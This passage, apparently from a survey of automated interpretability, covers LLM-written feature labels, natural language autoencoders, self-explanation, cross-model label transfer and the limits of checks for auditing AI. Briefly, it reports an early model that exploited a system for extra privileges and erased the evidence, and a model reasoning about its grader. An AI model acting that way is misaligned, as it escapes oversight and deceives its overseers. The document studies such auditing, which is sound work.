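| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Fuzzing | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Simulation | 0.26 | 0.36 |
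| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Simulation | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | Simulation | 0.30 | 0.36 |

A label chosen at random scores about 0.51 on fuzzing, so the smallest explainer already gets most of the available improvement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama adds 0.06, and Claude adds nothing further. Detection scores show the same pattern, at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.75 for the three models and 0.74 for people. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer tends to level off. However, they developed their prompts with Llama 70B and think Claude might have done better with prompts of its own.

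People still scored higher than models on simulation, as they did against GPT-4 in 2023. Their labels may be more exact in ways that yes-or-no tests can't measure. But the simulation scores cover only 100 features, and the choice of scorer matters at least as much as the choice of explainer. Using Claude instead of Llama 70B as the scorer raised the median simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33, while using Claude as the explainer raised it from 0.29 to 0.30.

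A difference of 0.01 between two explainers means very little. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini label the same features. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of detection scores was 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B, so the features kept roughly the same order whichever model wrote the labels. Drawing new passages disturbed that order far more. A researcher who changes the explainer and the passages together could therefore easily credit the explainer with a change that came from the passages. For fuzzing, however, changing the explainer disturbed the scores about as much as drawing new passages did.

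Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and no published comparison seems to have tested a 2026 frontier model on the same features with the same scorer. Most recent studies, including DECODE, have used cheap explainers, which is sensible for labelling thousands of units when stronger explainers no longer score higher. As a result, the evidence for a plateau comes from models that are now about two years old, labelling features of a model with nine billion parameters.

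### Which faults a stronger explainer can remove

A label can be poor because the explainer missed a pattern in the examples, because the examples contained too little information, or because the unit has no clean meaning. A stronger explainer can fix the first problem directly. Paulo and colleagues varied one factor at a time, and the next table shows the median scores.

| What changed | From | To | Fuzzing | Detection |
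|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Evidence | 10 examples | 40 examples | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Evidence | Strongest examples only | Examples from the whole activation range | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Unit, in Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | SAE features | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
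| Unit, in Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | SAE features | 0.55 to 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.83 |

Switching from neurons to SAE features had by far the largest effect. With Llama 70B as the explainer throughout, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above a random label, while SAE features from the same model scored above 0.8. This comparison somewhat favors neurons, because the group counted only the 32 most active at each token, which makes them sparser and easier to label. A better explainer might find some patterns in those neurons that Llama 70B missed, but the results of replacing Llama 70B with Claude on SAE features give little reason to expect a gain as large as the one from switching to SAE features.

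In 2023, Bills and colleagues got a similar result when they searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored an average of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, with the same explainer. Since the search selected directions for being explainable, its success doesn't show that the model uses them, but it does show that GPT-4's low scores on neurons were not simply due to a limit on what GPT-4 could describe. OpenAI also raised scores by training subject models with different activation functions, which again changed the units being explained rather than the explainer.

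The experts who used DECODE also attributed most failures to the features. If their rough estimates were right, an explainer that never missed a pattern would raise the share of well-explained features only from about half to between 53% and 56%. This assumes that a feature has no pattern whenever an expert sees none. But a feature might track something the expert didn't know enough to recognize, in which case a stronger explainer could explain features that now count as noise.

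The two changes in the evidence rows moved the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, but neither fills the more serious gaps in the evidence. Even a very strong explainer can't find a pattern in forty short passages if the feature depends on distant text, never fires in the sample or matters mainly for its effect on the output.

### Explainers that look for counterexamples

Another way to deal with missing evidence is to have the explainer suggest new inputs to test. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its labels, ran the subject model on them, and had GPT-4 revise the labels using the recorded activations, which improved the scores.

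An explainer that can test sentences on the unit could catch the mistake in the label "the numbers 2000 and 2001", which random text rarely exposes. It would write a sentence about 2001, find that the unit does not activate, and remove 2001 from the label. The same procedure can show that a label is too narrow, if the explainer tries 1999 or "two thousand" and the unit activates.

Later systems test and revise their labels. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who use counterexamples to guide revision, and Han and colleagues (2026), who use an agent to test labels. Han's system, SAGE, proposes a label, tests it against the feature's activations and refines it over several rounds. MAIA, an earlier agent, also ran repeated experiments to find the best description of units in vision models. Lamsiyah and colleagues think such methods are useful mainly because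 they make a label testable on hard negatives.

A stronger explainer should be better at this, since the task requires guessing where its own label is likely to fail. Explainer strength should therefore improve labels in a second way, which Paulo and colleagues' study could not detect because its three models all read a fixed set of examples. It is not yet clear whether the gain is large. A fair test would give weak and strong explainers the same number of experiments and score the final labels on passages that none of the explainers had written or seen.

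Repeated testing can't give a unit a clean meaning. A careful agent might find every word that a "starts with S" feature misses because of absorption, but if it tests one feature at a time, it has no reason to check which other features cover those words.

### Explainers trained for the task

Researchers can also train a model specifically to write labels. In 2024, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned both an explainer and a scorer for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the explainer write several labels for each neuron and kept the best one. This improved on prompting alone while keeping the cost low.

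Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used no example passages in *SAEVerbalizer*. They add a feature's direction from the SAE's dictionary to the explainer's computation at one layer, much as activation oracles receive whole activations, but at a fifth of the strength. They then train the later layers to produce Neuronpedia's label for the feature. They use a judge model to score whether the explainer's labels agree with Neuronpedia's on features it did not train on. All the test features had Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter.

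Gemma 3 27B's agreement with Neuronpedia on its own features rose from 1.6% before training to 36.4% after 1,500 examples and 52.3% after 48,000. Larger models also scored higher. With 12,000 training examples each, the versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters reached 19.6%, 32.9% and 48.1% on their own features from about a quarter of the way through the network. This is one of the few results in which the explainer and the model it explained both grew and the scores still improved. Meng and colleagues caution that each model had its own SAE, so some of the difference may come from the features. Agreement was lower for features deeper in the network, falling to 24.5% at layer 53 of the largest model, perhaps because fewer layers remain to process the direction.

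The same study tested whether a larger explainer does better on a smaller model's features. The researchers trained a linear adapter to convert directions from a small model's activation space into that of the 27-billion-parameter model, which could then read the small models' features without further training. For comparison, each small model was trained on 24,000 labels of its own features.

| Subject | Explainer | Agreement, standard test | Agreement, stricter test |
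|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | The same model | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | The same model | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% |

The stricter test uses only features whose Neuronpedia labels met a higher standard. An explainer 27 times as large was slightly better on the smallest model's features, and one nearly seven times as large was worse on the middle model's. This suggests that a small model explaining its own activations can compete with a much larger one that receives them through an adapter. Size may still help, since the adapter probably loses information and the large model had never trained on the small models' labels. Each setup was also run only once.

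Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is an awkward goal for a method meant to improve on them. Those labels come from language models reading strongly activating passages, and an explainer trained to imitate them will learn their mistakes. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is about lasting and eternal states, while the trained explainer's label is "forever", the word that most strongly activates the feature in every context the researchers examined. The explainer's label is arguably better, but a judge comparing the two could count it as an error. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and they say that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct.

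*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a way round this. It trains the explainer with preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two answers, and uses the feature's activations as guidance. In one example, Neuronpedia's label was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and specific objects used in it, and texts written to fit that label activated the feature strongly. In another example, the trained explainer found that a feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

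These are two selected cases. In both, texts written from the label activate the feature, so the label isn't too broad, but it could still leave out most of what the feature responds to. Rewarding strong activation alone would encourage an explainer to name only the strongest trigger. *SAEExplainer* also reports that its texts activated these features more strongly than any passage Neuronpedia had recorded, which is good evidence that each label names a real trigger, but not that it covers the others.

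### When the subject is as capable as the explainer

Labelling studies have not yet tested the case that matters most for the plan to leave concept mapping to AI assistants, where a weak explainer describes a clearly stronger subject model. Feldhus and Kopf tabulate fourteen studies in which a language model wrote the descriptions, and none of them tested this case. The largest subject with a stated size has nine billion parameters.

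The 2023 finding that scores fell with larger subject models seems relevant because the explainer, GPT-4, stayed the same while the subjects grew more capable. But the neurons being explained also changed, and OpenAI suggested that later layers are harder to explain. For SAE features, Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. So the decline may have been mostly a problem with neurons.

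Results from vision models are also mixed on whether more capable networks are harder or easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues that tested people on 80 features from each of nine vision and vision-language networks. That study concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable. The newer paper criticizes it for relying on polysemantic neurons and for using a forced-choice test that people could pass partly by elimination. Superposition can affect neurons in some models more than in others, so comparing neurons may hide real differences between models.

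An existing comparison happens to include an explainer about as strong as its subject model. Llama 3.1 8B is slightly smaller than Gemma 2 9B, and its labels for Gemma's features had a median fuzzing score of 0.70. Labels by Llama 70B, which is almost eight times Gemma's size, scored 0.76, so the smaller explainer did only moderately worse. But the features were ordinary ones, such as words, phrases and topics, which both models probably know well. The result therefore doesn't show how an explainer would do with features that only the stronger model understands.

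The other way to get an explainer as strong as its subject is to use the subject itself. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles start from copies of the subject, and so do the explainers that Meng and colleagues trained on their own features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. They used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations of what a model's features encode, how its internal activations affect one another, and which input tokens influenced an output. They then fine-tuned models to write such explanations. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was significantly more capable. They call this advantage privileged access.

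If that result holds widely, an explainer's strength matters less than its familiarity with the model it explains, and the best explainer for a very capable model may be a copy of that model. Meng and colleagues' comparison on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma fits this, subject to the reservations about the adapter. A copy is as capable as the model it explains, so it avoids the problem of a weak explainer. But the quality of its training examples still matters. Li and colleagues' training explanations come from existing methods, so a self-explainer trained this way inherits those methods' errors.

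In the 2026 research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez treats the result as evidence for privileged access but warns against relying on self-explanation, because the reasoning models write out often doesn't match the computation behind their answers. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice a mistake. By that standard, a system trained to predict well might write explanations that sound correct but don't help anyone catch errors, and a more capable system could have the same fault.

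Nobody seems to have tested a clearly weaker explainer on a stronger subject model, so it is uncertain whether the difficulty of labelling depends on the gap in ability between them. One could argue that it doesn't, because an explainer reads passages with marked words and says what they have in common, and a feature for the word "buffer" is equally easy to recognize in a small model and a large one. On this view, labelling requires some minimum ability that doesn't rise with the subject's, and the small differences between Llama 70B and Claude are what one would expect above that minimum.

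Paulo and colleagues give a reason to think otherwise. To explain a feature by the inputs that activate it, the explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to the feature, which may be hard when the subject model is highly capable and working on a difficult task. Suppose a feature fires wherever a proof contains a subtle error. An explainer that can't find the errors would see unrelated proofs and write "mathematical arguments", which is too broad. A person checking the label would probably blame the feature if they couldn't find the errors either.

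They suggest that a feature's effect on the output might be easy to describe even then. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its inputs have no simple description, and its input-based label got a detection score of only 0.6. To describe such effects, they amplified a feature on ten prompts and gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, a list of the tokens whose probabilities rose most. This explainer was slightly smaller than the subject model. Its descriptions scored better on generated text than the same descriptions assigned to the wrong features, and SAE features scored better than random directions.

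An explainer model of roughly the subject model's size can describe some effects on output that a reader of the inputs alone would miss, but only if it can recognize those effects. A list of words about reputation is easy to summarize. But if a feature changed which step a stronger model chose in a long proof, it might raise the probability of symbols that mean nothing to a weaker explainer.

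## What the record implies for translating the concepts of stronger models

OpenAI hoped that neuron labels would be a first step towards AI assistants that explain models far more capable than GPT-2. Getting from the labels to that goal takes at least five premises:

1. Language models can write descriptions of another model's internal states that are true as well as plausible.
2. People have checks that can tell a true description from a false one.
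3. Better assistants will write better descriptions, even of models as capable as themselves.
4. Success with single units will carry over to whole concepts, such as whether the diamond is in the vault or what a model is trying to achieve.
5. A description that fits the cases people have checked will also fit the cases they haven't.

If all five held, people could act on an AI assistant's translation of a future model's concepts. There is good evidence that descriptions contain true information, but almost none that they would stay accurate in new situations.

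### What the descriptions have got right

Scores collapse when researchers shuffle the labels, so labels clearly carry some information about their units. Descriptions of whole activations have also led people to faults that they then confirmed by other means, as when Anthropic traced a language-switching bug to training data. Šekrst and Geld describe another case, in which a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. NLA descriptions pointed to a cached answer, and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another, supported this explanation.

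Researchers now commonly use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two examples from Anthropic. While Claude Opus 4.8 was in training, NLAs helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLAs described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. A person can confirm the exploit and the cleanup from the model's actions, but its motive is much harder to confirm.

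Bazzani and Mossing also built a test with known answers. Qwen3-8B, an open model, guessed the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had computed but didn't report when asked.

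Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. For these questions, a stronger model reading the text was more useful than access to a weaker model's internals. An auditor would also learn little about Opus 4.8 itself from this test, because that would require attributes that Opus represents but can't reliably state, and these get harder to find as models improve.

Despite these successes, descriptions have been plausible much more often than accurate. Even the best-scoring neuron labels of 2023 missed half of what activated their neurons, and the text doesn't support most of the specific claims in the released NLAs' descriptions.

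### Checks that share the labels' weaknesses

Checks may not catch inaccurate descriptions, because a check often has the same weakness as the description it tests. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the 2023 labels, for example, and an NLA's reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's own descriptions.

Chen gives another example of a check that works well only on data like its training data. The small scorer trained on Neuronpedia's stored passages lost 63% of its score on passages cut at random points from ordinary text. A test can also measure something other than what people want to know. Denamganaï cites Chalnev's early work, in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at sorting the same activations into categories, and Chalnev took the high figure mostly as a sign that the training loop worked.

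One response is to check claims during training. After 500 rounds of ordinary NLA training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded claims it could verify and penalized claims it could show to be false. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the NLA did about as well as before on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A judge can't easily mark a vague claim false, so the NLA could avoid the penalty without becoming more informative.

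The ordinary reward has a similar problem. In another test, the model had to answer a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description included a plausible solution technique. Scores on this test and the historical-period test rose for the first 100 rounds and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. A stronger assistant would probably be better at satisfying whatever check people gave it, so greater capability alone would not solve this.

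Interventions and searches of the training data are better checks because they don't depend on the description. But both take work for every claim, and labelling was supposed to avoid that work.

### Carrying labels from one model to another

Stronger explainers have brought only limited gains on SAE features, and it is uncertain how well they would explain models as capable as themselves. If different models represent the world in similar ways, researchers could label one model carefully and transfer its labels to others, so they might not need an explainer for the others. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Atlas-Alignment*, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and their machine-written labels, which together they call a Concept Atlas.

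They ran the same texts through Gemma and through a subject model. For each text, they recorded the highest activation that each unit reached, because the two models split text into tokens differently. This produced two tables, $A_s$ for the subject's units and $A_c$ for the atlas features, with a row for each text and a column for each unit. They then looked for the matrix $\mathbf{T}$ that best turns one table into the other:

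$$\mathbf{T} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{T}} \|A_s - A_c \mathbf{T}^{\top}\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}\mathbf{T}^{\top} = \mathbf{I}$$

The constraint restricts the method to rotating or reflecting the space. Each row of $\mathbf{T}$ describes one subject unit as a combination of atlas features. Suppose the atlas has a "chess" feature and a "dreams" feature, and the subject has two neurons, the first firing on texts about dreams and the second on texts about chess. The best $\mathbf{T}$ then swaps the columns, so a search for "chess" returns the second neuron without anyone having to read what either neuron responds to.

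The researchers used a query built from atlas features about secrets and deception to find two units in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to such text. They also tested the method more systematically on GPT-2, three Qwen models, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For 100 randomly chosen atlas features, they ranked half a million new texts by how strongly the matching direction in the subject model responded. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is higher when the right texts are near the top. Scores were between 0.36 and 0.49 for most of the models and layers, against 0.046 for a random ranking, so much of the meaning carried over but a good deal was lost.

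Another test gave a much higher figure. GPT-4o mini wrote 20 passages for the existing label of each of 454 Llama neurons, and Puri and colleagues used those passages as a query to see how high the right neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 means the right neuron always came first. But they had kept only neurons that had reliable labels and responded to their own passages more strongly than any other neuron did. They also give the score for random guessing as 0.015, which is what one would expect if each neuron was ranked against only the other 453 and not the whole layer.

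Finally, they steered Llama towards ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were on topic, and the score was the share of the possible increase in on-topic answers that steering achieved at the best strength for each concept. Averaged over five layers, directions computed inside Llama from examples of each concept scored 37.8, and directions carried over from Gemma scored 32.2. The carried-over directions can therefore affect the output as intended, which is a stronger result than matching activations. However, the score doesn't measure whether the text remained coherent.

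This is some of the better evidence for optimism, because a labelled model with two billion parameters proved useful for interpreting models with eight billion. It also gives some support to the idea that models converge on similar concepts as they improve. But the method can describe a unit only in terms of features already in the atlas. The constraint gives every row of $\mathbf{T}$ a length of 1, so each subject unit gets a full-strength description even if nothing in the atlas matches it. If a stronger model had a concept that Gemma lacked, the method would describe it with whatever atlas features tended to be active on the same texts. Any errors in the original labels would also carry over.

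An NLA can also carry over to a fine-tuned copy of its own subject model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on twelve copies that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers trained only on the original models stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between a copy's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of their test models. Fine-tuning is a much smaller change than moving to a new generation of models, so these results don't show whether an NLA would be useful there.

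### Conclusions that depend on several labels

A labelling study scores units one at a time, but a safety question usually involves several at once. To judge whether a model is about to mislead its user, an auditor might depend on five labels, for the user, the model's own reply, a false statement, an intention and concealment. If each label is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, all five are right with probability $p^5$.

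| Assumed chance that each label is right | All five right if errors are independent | Possible range if errors are related |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8% | 0% to 60% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 95% to 99% |

These probabilities are assumptions, because none of the published scores measures the chance that a label is right. The 0.60 is not especially pessimistic, since the experts who tested DECODE classed only about half of an SAE's features as well explained. A label that was right 95% of the time would be far better than anything in the published audits, but a conclusion based on five such labels would still fail nearly a quarter of the time.

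The last column of the table allows for shared errors. The chance that all five labels are right is highest when they fail together, because they are then all correct the rest of the time. It is lowest when their errors never coincide, and is then $1 - 5(1-p)$, or zero if that is negative. Shared errors can therefore make a chain of labels more reliable than it would be if the errors were independent.

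Checking is less reliable when the checker shares the explainer's blind spots. Suppose that 60% of the explainer's labels are right, and that a checker accepts all of these and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. About 94% of the accepted labels are then right ($0.60/(0.60+0.04) \approx 0.94$), and a conclusion that needs five of them to be right holds 72% of the time, if errors are independent. Now suppose that the checker accepts half of the wrong labels because of a shared blind spot, and still catches nine in ten of the rest. Only about 73% of the accepted labels are then right ($0.60/(0.60+0.20+0.02) \approx 0.73$), and the conclusion holds 21% of the time. Using one model as both explainer and checker, or two models trained on similar text, risks this problem.

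Wrong labels matter much less when an auditor is searching for something than when drawing a conclusion. If any one of five labels would lead the auditor to the right part of the model, and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the search succeeds 99% of the time. If the five labels always fail together, it succeeds only 60% of the time.

Correct labels might still lead to a wrong conclusion, because they can leave out how the concepts relate. Labels for "user", "trust" and "money" don't show who trusts whom with the money. Barez makes this point about methods that reduce an activation to a list of 16 independent concepts. He proposes graphs that record how concepts combine and feed into one another, but so far this is a research agenda without results.

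### Extending a concept to new cases

The label for a translated value or goal is least trustworthy in untested situations, where people would most want to rely on it. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring labels might do very poorly on text unlike the test text, because they describe a correlation without explaining the mechanism. For example, the label "wants to help the user" could fit a state that tracks whether the user will approve. Helpfulness and approval are hard to tell apart on ordinary text, but they differ when a user is pleased by something harmful.

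Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could use an NLA description to tell why a model got a question wrong. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to the right answer 30 times and then to a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, the judge had to decide whether the mark was the cause, which depends on what the model would have done without it. Performance did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and better NLAs didn't help. They also cite work in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances.

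There is also a more general argument, made in response to ARC's report, that it may be impossible to automate ontology identification with a guarantee of safety. Suppose a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a definite answer in every case under consideration, and people can answer it perfectly in an easy set of cases, for instance when the plan uses only one actuator. An automated ontology identifier would take a predictor and labelled examples from the easy set and return a reporter guaranteed never to answer yes when the true answer is no, and to answer yes correctly in at least one case outside the easy set.

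If such a method existed, every new yes would be correct, so one could add those cases to the labelled examples, train a new predictor on a different prediction task, and run the method again on the larger set. As long as one could always find a suitable predictor, the process would stop only when no cases were left. A finite, narrow set of examples would then have produced correct answers to the question in every case.

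Past examples of a concept seem unlikely to settle how to extend it, because that often depends on what people want the concept for. The organizers of a paragliding event divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. The organizers could reasonably have extended the categories in more than one way, and a list of earlier pilots would not have settled the matter, so they chose according to their purposes.

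A stranger example is mirroring an object atom by atom. Nobody would mind if this happened to the diamond. A mirrored dog would look healthy but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to distinguish moving a dog, which is harmless, from mirroring it, which is not. According to the argument, that distinction would have to come from somewhere other than the labelled examples. The argument is not a proof, and it would not rule out people coming to understand a model piece by piece.

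Several objections weaken the argument. One is that the surprising result depends on always finding another suitable predictor, which is too much to assume. Another is that the argument begins with questions that have definite answers and ends with cases in which the meaning of the question is unclear. A third is that a reporter might be allowed to answer "ambiguous". A planner could then choose only plans in which the diamond is unambiguously safe, and nobody would need to settle the odd cases. The reply is that recognizing which cases are odd also takes knowledge of what people care about, as the dog and the diamond illustrate.

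Other objections to the perfect guarantee are that no reporter could be certain and that a small error rate builds up over repeated use. If each round had a 99.9% chance of adding only correct cases, the chance of 1,000 rounds without a mistake would be about 37%. One suggested remedy was to require agreement between several reporters that used different sensors, such as cameras and microphones. Critics replied that reporters can share their mistakes, in which case combining them adds nothing.

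The argument also applies less directly to language models than to a reporter that knows only its labelled examples. An assistant trained on a vast amount of human writing already knows a good deal about what people mean by "healthy" and why they care. That knowledge could provide the missing information, but it wouldn't guarantee a correct translation. In the forum thread *how are you dealing with ontology identification*, one commenter compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that no learning method is best across all conceivable problems. Machine learning works anyway because the world is orderly, and the correct translation might likewise emerge by default. The commenter thinks this could happen but would be scary to rely on, and doesn't think we have the same kind of evidence from experience for ontology identification.

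### How translation would differ from labelling

Translating the concepts of stronger models will be harder in some ways than the record suggests. Most of the successful labels name things people already had words for, while a stronger model may have concepts that people lack. A labelling study can also be useful even if it leaves half of its units unexplained, but someone who needs to know about the diamond can't skip the feature that tracks it.

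Labelling studies also measure errors on text that nobody chose to cause errors, whereas a system that searches for plans would effectively search for errors too. Suppose a translator wrongly rates one plan in a hundred as safe, independently of the others. If the system considers 100 plans, the chance that at least one is wrongly rated safe is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If such plans also look unusually good, the system will tend to choose them. An assistant could also mislabel something on purpose, and checks designed for honest mistakes might miss it.

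Other differences make translation easier. Explainers have labelled units in bulk, for a fraction of a cent each. Researchers could instead spend months on a single important question, with a much stronger assistant that ran its own experiments. They could look for the diamond in any combination of activations, not only in the units that an SAE happened to produce, many of which seem to have no coherent meaning. The assistant could even be a copy of the model, though it might not be able to put the model's concepts into human terms. So the low scores of past labels don't show that careful translation would fail.

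### Uses the record supports

Descriptions are already good enough to help with searches. Someone looking for a model's representation of deception can use labels, or a map like Atlas-Alignment, to narrow many thousands of units to a few candidates and then read the passages that activate them, so a wrong label wastes only a few minutes. Because of absorption and missing features, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the model lacks the representation.

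They are also good enough to suggest hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld borrow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how somebody arrives at a hypothesis and what justifies it. A hypothesis from a bad source can still be useful if something else tests it, as the training data did in the language-switching case. For a hidden goal, there may be no independent way to test the hypothesis.

A third use is triage, which means deciding what people should look at first. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain a hidden problem, and that descriptions flag 80% of these and 5% of the rest. Auditors would then have 515 transcripts to read, of which 16, or about 3%, contain a problem, compared with 0.2% if they had picked transcripts at random. The other four transcripts with problems would go unread. The descriptions would therefore help auditors choose what to read, but they would not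 be a good reason to declare the model safe.

An unverified translation should not be the basis for a safety decision, such as releasing a model because no description mentioned a dangerous goal. Nobody has shown that descriptions of goals are accurate, that the available checks would catch a false one, or that a correct one would remain correct when the model meets new circumstances. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts might treat a description as testimony, and the lack of one as proof of innocence. A developer can still base a decision on what a description led people to find, such as a faulty set of training examples, because that finding doesn't depend on whether the description was true.
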